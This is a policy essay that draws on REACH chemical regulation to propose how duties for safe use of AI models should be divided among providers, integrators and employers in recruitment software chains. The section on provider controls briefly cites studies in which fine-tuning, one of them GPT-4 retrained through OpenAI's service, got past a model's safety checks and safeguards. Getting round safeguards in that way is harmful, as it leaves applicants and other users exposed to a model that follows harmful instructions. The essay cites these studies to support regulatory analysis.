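In the specimen document, the provider has to give a reason for each use it advises against, and distinguish uses it hasn't tested from uses that failed the test. It can require only precautions that it used in the test, so it can't require a review of every CV unless it tested with that review in place and recorded how long the review took. Other suggestions would go under a separate heading for good practice, as in ECHA's example scenarios.

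A provider could still state that it supports no high-risk uses at all. For some models that would be true, and an integrator could choose another provider. The statement is less believable from a company whose sales staff offer the model to recruitment firms, and Schnurr includes such marketing in the conduct that should override an exclusion in the terms.

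## Which duties and checks would make safe-use conditions hold along the AI chain?

A model provider's safe-use document might be accurate and still not help job applicants. The integrator might use the model for something the provider never tested, or not learn that the latest version reads dates differently. Firms have failed in similar ways under REACH, so its record helps to show which duties an AI regime would need besides the document.

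### Checking the assessment before anyone copies it

Chemical suppliers often passed on exact copies of incorrect safety reports. ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) recommended automatically checking some of the reports' content when companies register a substance.

The AI Act requires a provider to document its model and lets the authorities ask for the documentation, but nobody has to check it before integrators rely on it. An AI regime could make providers file their safe-use documents for high-risk uses with the AI Office. Software could then reject a document that names no model version, or that requires a precaution the provider didn't use in the test. Software couldn't check whether the test CVs were realistic, so an independent tester would also have to repeat some of the tests with CVs the provider had never seen.

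Choosing those tests at random would miss most mistakes. If 20 of 100 documents were faulty and the tester repeated the tests behind 10 of the 100, it would find about two of the faulty ones. It should start with the models that the most integrators use, because mistakes there spread furthest.

### Checking that the provider has covered the use

Chemical users whose work falls outside the supplier's exposure scenario have several options, but inspectors found that they almost never wrote their own safety report. The AI Act requires the recruitment software company to manage its system's risks, but not specifically to compare its product with the conditions in which the provider tested the model.

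A new duty could require the company to make that comparison in writing before launch. If the languages, type of job or precautions didn't match, it would have to change its product, choose another model, run its own test, or ask the provider to assess the use.

REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006) has a useful rule for when a supplier refuses a request to support a use. Under Article 37, a supplier that can't support a use for health or environmental reasons may not supply downstream users without including those reasons in the safety information. Under a similar AI rule, a provider whose model failed a recruitment test would have to tell all its integrators about the failure, including those that never asked.

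Suppliers might fear getting too many requests. Schnurr suggests that they should have to answer only requests tied to a specific legal duty of the system's maker, and that the maker may ask for more when a component has more influence on the system's risks. This is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because a component's influence may not be clear until something goes wrong. For example, a tool that converts PDFs to text may look harmless but create risks by garbling dates.

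### Combining conditions from several models and tools

REACH requires formulators to use the information they receive about each ingredient, but doesn't specify how to combine it. Just over half the formulators in REF-5 relied on their own experts' judgement to choose precautions. The AI Act similarly makes integrators responsible for the accuracy of the whole system, but doesn't specify how they should reconcile their suppliers' conditions.

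A default rule could limit the product to the uses that all its components support. If the scoring model covers English and Portuguese and the date reader covers English and Spanish, the integrator can offer only English unless it tests another language itself. It would also have to keep every supplier's precautions except those its own tests showed were unnecessary.

Some suppliers' precautions conflict. For example, the scoring model's provider might have tested it on CVs without names, to reduce bias, while the date reader's provider requires a recruiter to check the original CV, which shows the applicant's name. The integrator could hide names from the model and show them to the recruiter, but neither supplier has tested that arrangement.

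Errors also accumulate. Suppose three components process each CV correctly 95%, 97% and 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. The share of CVs that get through without an error is

$$0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.98 \approx 90\%.$$

Each component would meet a 5% limit on errors, but about one CV in ten would contain a mistake. The integrator therefore has to test the assembled product even if every supplier's document is correct.

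The integrator cannot do this in full when an agent chooses its own tools. The integrator could restrict the agent to services whose conditions it has read, but this would remove some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

### Telling customers about changes

A chemical supplier must send a revised safety data sheet to everyone it supplied in the previous 12 months, but some suppliers had no routine for doing so. A model provider must keep its documentation up to date and available, which it can do by replacing a file on its website. The maker of a high-risk system must inform deployers when it corrects a system that breaks the Act's rules, but a model provider has no similar duty to alert integrators.

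Schnurr recommends using both information that a supplier sends unasked ("push") and information that a customer requests ("pull"). Customers can't ask about a change they don't know has happened, and a supplier can't guess every question that a particular product will raise.

The REACH record supports making it the default for suppliers to send any information that affects safety without waiting for a request. Nearly all the users who lacked exposure scenarios had never asked their supplier why. A rule could require a model provider to notify every customer that had used the model in the past 12 months, both before changing a version and as soon as it confirmed a serious new failure. Notifying customers should be easier than in chemicals, since a provider that serves its model online has a list of active accounts. The integrator would then have to tell employers within a fixed period.

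A company that receives a notice every week will stop reading them, so each notice should state which uses the change affects.

### Getting reports back to the provider

Chemical users must report new hazards to their suppliers, but they gain little by doing so and risk losing support for their use. Under the AI Act, employers' reports go to the integrator and the authorities but need not reach the model provider, even when only the provider can fix the fault.

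The missing duties are for integrators to forward reports about the model to the provider, and for the provider to investigate them and warn other integrators that use the model for the same purpose. Pooling reports would reveal problems that no single integrator could see. If 40 integrators each noticed three odd rejections a year, each might dismiss them as chance, but a provider that received all 120 reports could look for a pattern.

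The provider should also have to give reasonable notice before it withdraws support for a use with a reported problem, unless continuing would be dangerous. Otherwise, an integrator might protect its product by not reporting problems.

Schnurr suggests an industry database of AI incidents, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity, with safeguards for trade secrets and competition law. This would help integrators that don't know who made a component. It would work better if firms had to contribute, because Schnurr acknowledges that the agreements between them may break down after a serious incident.

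### Keeping records

Firms seem to obey REACH's rule that they keep safety information for ten years, as only 3% were in breach in REF-5. But only about half the formulators and distributors kept records of what they passed up the chain.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to generate logs, and the integrator must keep the logs that it controls. Schnurr points out that the integrator typically has no access to the logs of a model that runs on the supplier's servers. The integrator may therefore know that an applicant got a low score in March but be unable to find out which version of the model misread the CV.

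Each log entry should identify that version, and the integrator should keep the safe-use document that applied at the time. Somebody also has to keep the old model so that others can repeat tests on it. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a voluntary repository of original models. Under a new law, if a provider hadn't deposited a copy, courts could presume that the original model was at fault unless the provider produced evidence to the contrary. The provider could show that evidence privately to a neutral third party.

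A central store of valuable models would attract thieves. It might be safer for each provider to keep its own retired versions and run tests on them at an investigator's request, although the investigator would then have to trust that the provider was testing the right version.

### Direct from each supplier, or link by link?

The recruitment software company might buy a general assistant that another firm built on the provider's model, instead of buying from the model provider directly. Schnurr compares two ways to pass information down such a chain. Each supplier could inform the recruitment company directly, or the model provider could inform the assistant's maker, which would then inform its customer.

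Schnurr prefers the second, link-by-link arrangement. A company can't make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and a supplier may not know that its product is part of a recruitment system. Passing information link by link also requires far fewer agreements. Suppose 300 recruitment software companies each buy from one of three assistant makers, and every assistant uses the same four models from four providers. Direct transfer would require five agreements per company, or 1,500. Link-by-link transfer would require

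$$300 + 3 \times 4 = 312.$$

The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities. The series had industry support, but the practical argument is good regardless. Schnurr would limit the legal duty to direct contractors, though, so it wouldn't cover the model provider in this example. The recruitment software company would depend on whatever the assistant's maker had negotiated, and Schnurr leaves the duties further up the chain to future guidance. A link-by-link AI rule should put a duty on every supplier, as REACH does.

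Even with that duty, chemical information gets lost. A small failure rate at each sale adds up over several sales, and errors in the original information reach everyone. Brown describes a similar problem in electronics. A Brazilian police investigation in 2021 found that companies had been extracting gold illegally from indigenous land since 2015. Some of that gold may have ended up in phones and games consoles, even though the electronics industry had supplier codes of conduct and audits.

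A mixed arrangement would avoid some of these losses. Firms would make agreements only with their direct suppliers, but the model provider would publish its safe-use document, without the confidential parts, under a permanent reference number. Each firm would pass on the number with its own document. The recruitment software company could then check what it received against the published version for anything missing or out of date.

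### Can a supplier rule out high-risk uses?

Schnurr proposes letting suppliers exclude high-risk uses unless they have knowingly accepted one. This would keep rules meant for recruitment software from spreading to ordinary digital services. Without it, some suppliers might refuse to deal with makers of high-risk systems, including those working on medical treatment, where AI could bring large benefits.

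Every leading model provider might add the same exclusion. Integrators would still need a model, so some would use one despite the exclusion and have no right to the error rates they need.

An exclusion should therefore come with conditions. The provider should have to say whether it has tested the use and, if so, what problems it found. It should also have to enforce the exclusion where it can. If a provider that serves its model online learns that a customer is using it to rank CVs, it should either stop that use or accept the duties that come with it. Schnurr's exception for known uses has a similar aim, but an integrator may struggle to prove what its supplier knew.

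### Who should bear the duties?

The best argument for putting most duties on model providers is that they are few and have money and expertise. Many already monitor customers' activity, limit how much customers can retrain a model, and test how it performs with added tools, according to Williams and colleagues. A law could require all providers to do so. But providers can't foresee every modification a customer might make, and they might protect themselves by banning most modifications. A provider could also evade a narrowly written rule by having a subsidiary do the retraining.

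Regulating the firms that modify models would let authorities act against whoever created the danger. Modifying a model can be cheap, and Williams and colleagues cite research in which retraining on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. But regulating these firms would be difficult because there are so many. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

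Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on model providers, and regulate modifiers only if that proved insufficient. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. Any later rules would cover only firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly change its safeguards significantly or have other reason to believe they have created an unacceptable risk. Those firms would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or under control. The rules would probably not cover an integrator that retrains a model on biased hiring decisions, since this may not affect any safeguard or seem dangerous enough to be an unacceptable risk.

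Hacker and Holweg argue for shared compliance, in which the provider tests the original model, the integrator that modified it runs the same tests on the new version, and they compare the results. For example, if the original misreads 4% of Portuguese dates and the retrained version misreads 15%, the integrator's training is the likely cause, so the integrator has to fix it. If both versions misread 15%, the problem lies with the provider.

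Hacker and Holweg would also base an integrator's duties on how substantial its modification is, rather than only on whether it has become a model provider. A substantial modification would require a risk evaluation in advance, while a minor one would require only an internal analysis and documentation. They would consider the likely consequences as well as computing power, so a small amount of training on biased data could count as substantial even though it would fall thousands of times below the EU's computing threshold.

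The comparison is less useful when the model hasn't changed but its errors matter more. An integrator could leave the date reader unchanged and double the points for experience. Each misread date would then lose an applicant twice as many points, but both models would get the same test result.

Shared compliance still suits safe-use conditions best, because each firm can do something the others can't. But suppliers and users of chemicals tend to blame one another for bad information, so the law should make one firm responsible for each task. The provider would test the supported uses and announce changes, the integrator would test the finished product, and the employer would do the human review.

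### What providers can enforce, and what happens with open weights

A provider that serves its model online can enforce some conditions through software. It could warn the integrator when a CV arrives in an unsupported language, or keep a product on the tested version until the integrator approves a new one. Williams and colleagues list stronger measures, such as vetting customers before they may retrain a model, limiting how much they can retrain it, and revoking access after a breach.

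These controls work even if nobody reads the document, but they can't replace it. If a provider required a recruiter's name before the software rejected anyone, the recruiter could still type it in without opening the CV. Determined customers can also evade controls. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to follow harmful instructions, despite checks on the training data and the model's output. Closer monitoring would catch more abuse, but the provider might have to store applicants' data for longer.

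Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Once a developer releases them openly, it can't take them back or block a use. It can still test the model before release, including how the model behaves after likely modifications, and leave a safety margin for changes it didn't test. An integrator with the weights also has one advantage over a customer of a closed service, since it can examine and repair the model itself. The duties would therefore fall differently:

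| Duty | Model served online | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source assessment | Provider tests the service that customers receive | Developer tests the released file; integrator tests its own installation |
| Check that the use is covered | Integrator checks, and provider can block some unsupported uses | Integrator checks, and nobody can block the use |
| Combining conditions | Integrator tests the assembled product | The same |
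| Notice of changes | Provider notifies active customers | Developer publishes a notice, and the download site alerts registered users |
| Reports of problems | Provider can repair the model for everyone | Developer can release a repaired version, which each integrator must install |
| Records | Provider keeps retired versions | Integrator keeps a copy of the file it used |

The main gap with open weights is that notices may not reach people who copied the file from another user, because they may not appear on any list. Integrators that use open weights should have to check the developer's page for warnings at fixed intervals. If the developer has stopped maintaining the model, the integrator has to find new faults itself or choose another model.

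### Small firms, cost and inspection

Full testing could be too expensive for a small integrator. Hacker and Holweg would let smaller firms that mainly customise ready-made models use templates, codes of conduct and a simpler analysis of the consequences, without reducing their liability for harm. That seems fair for a company whose product affects few people, but a small company that screens a million applicants should have to do the full testing.

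Sharing the tests would save more money than exempting firms from them. Suppose a recruitment test costs €20,000. If 40 integrators each run it, they spend €800,000 in total. If the provider runs it once and splits the cost among them, each pays €500. The real saving would be smaller, because the integrators would still have to test their own products and the provider would have to repeat its test for each new version.

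Cheaper compliance would also make enforcement more effective. For many breaches, the AI Act's lower cap for smaller firms would limit the fine for one with a turnover of €2 million to 3%, or €60,000. If inspectors visited one firm in 20 each year and always imposed the maximum, the average cost of ignoring the rules would be

$$\frac{60{,}000}{20} = €3{,}000 \text{ a year}.$$

This wouldn't persuade a firm to spend €20,000 on a test, but it might persuade the firm to spend €2,500 if the provider's work had cut its share to that amount. The threat of having to withdraw the product would add pressure. REACH inspectors mostly gave advice and fined few companies, so it would be unrealistic to count on frequent maximum fines.

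Under the Act's existing division of work, the AI Office would check model providers, and national authorities would check separate integrators and employers. At the employer, an inspector could ask for records of the human review and sample rejected CVs to see whether anyone corrected the dates. Anti-discrimination or data protection authorities could join these visits, as labour inspectors joined 325 of the 519 inspections of chemical users in REF-5.

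Inspectors would need training or outside help to judge the tests themselves. ECHA recommended similar training for any future project on the quality of exposure scenarios. Williams and colleagues warn that if many more firms had to produce detailed safety arguments, there might be too few experts to write them and regulators might not have enough time to read them. That risk is another reason to concentrate the hardest technical work on a few widely used models.

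An inspector who finds a fault in the model while checking an employer must also be able to get the model's provider to correct it. The national authority should have to refer the case to the AI Office, and the AI Office should have to tell the authority what the provider has done. In the meantime, the integrator would have to warn its other customers, since they may be rejecting applicants because of the same fault.
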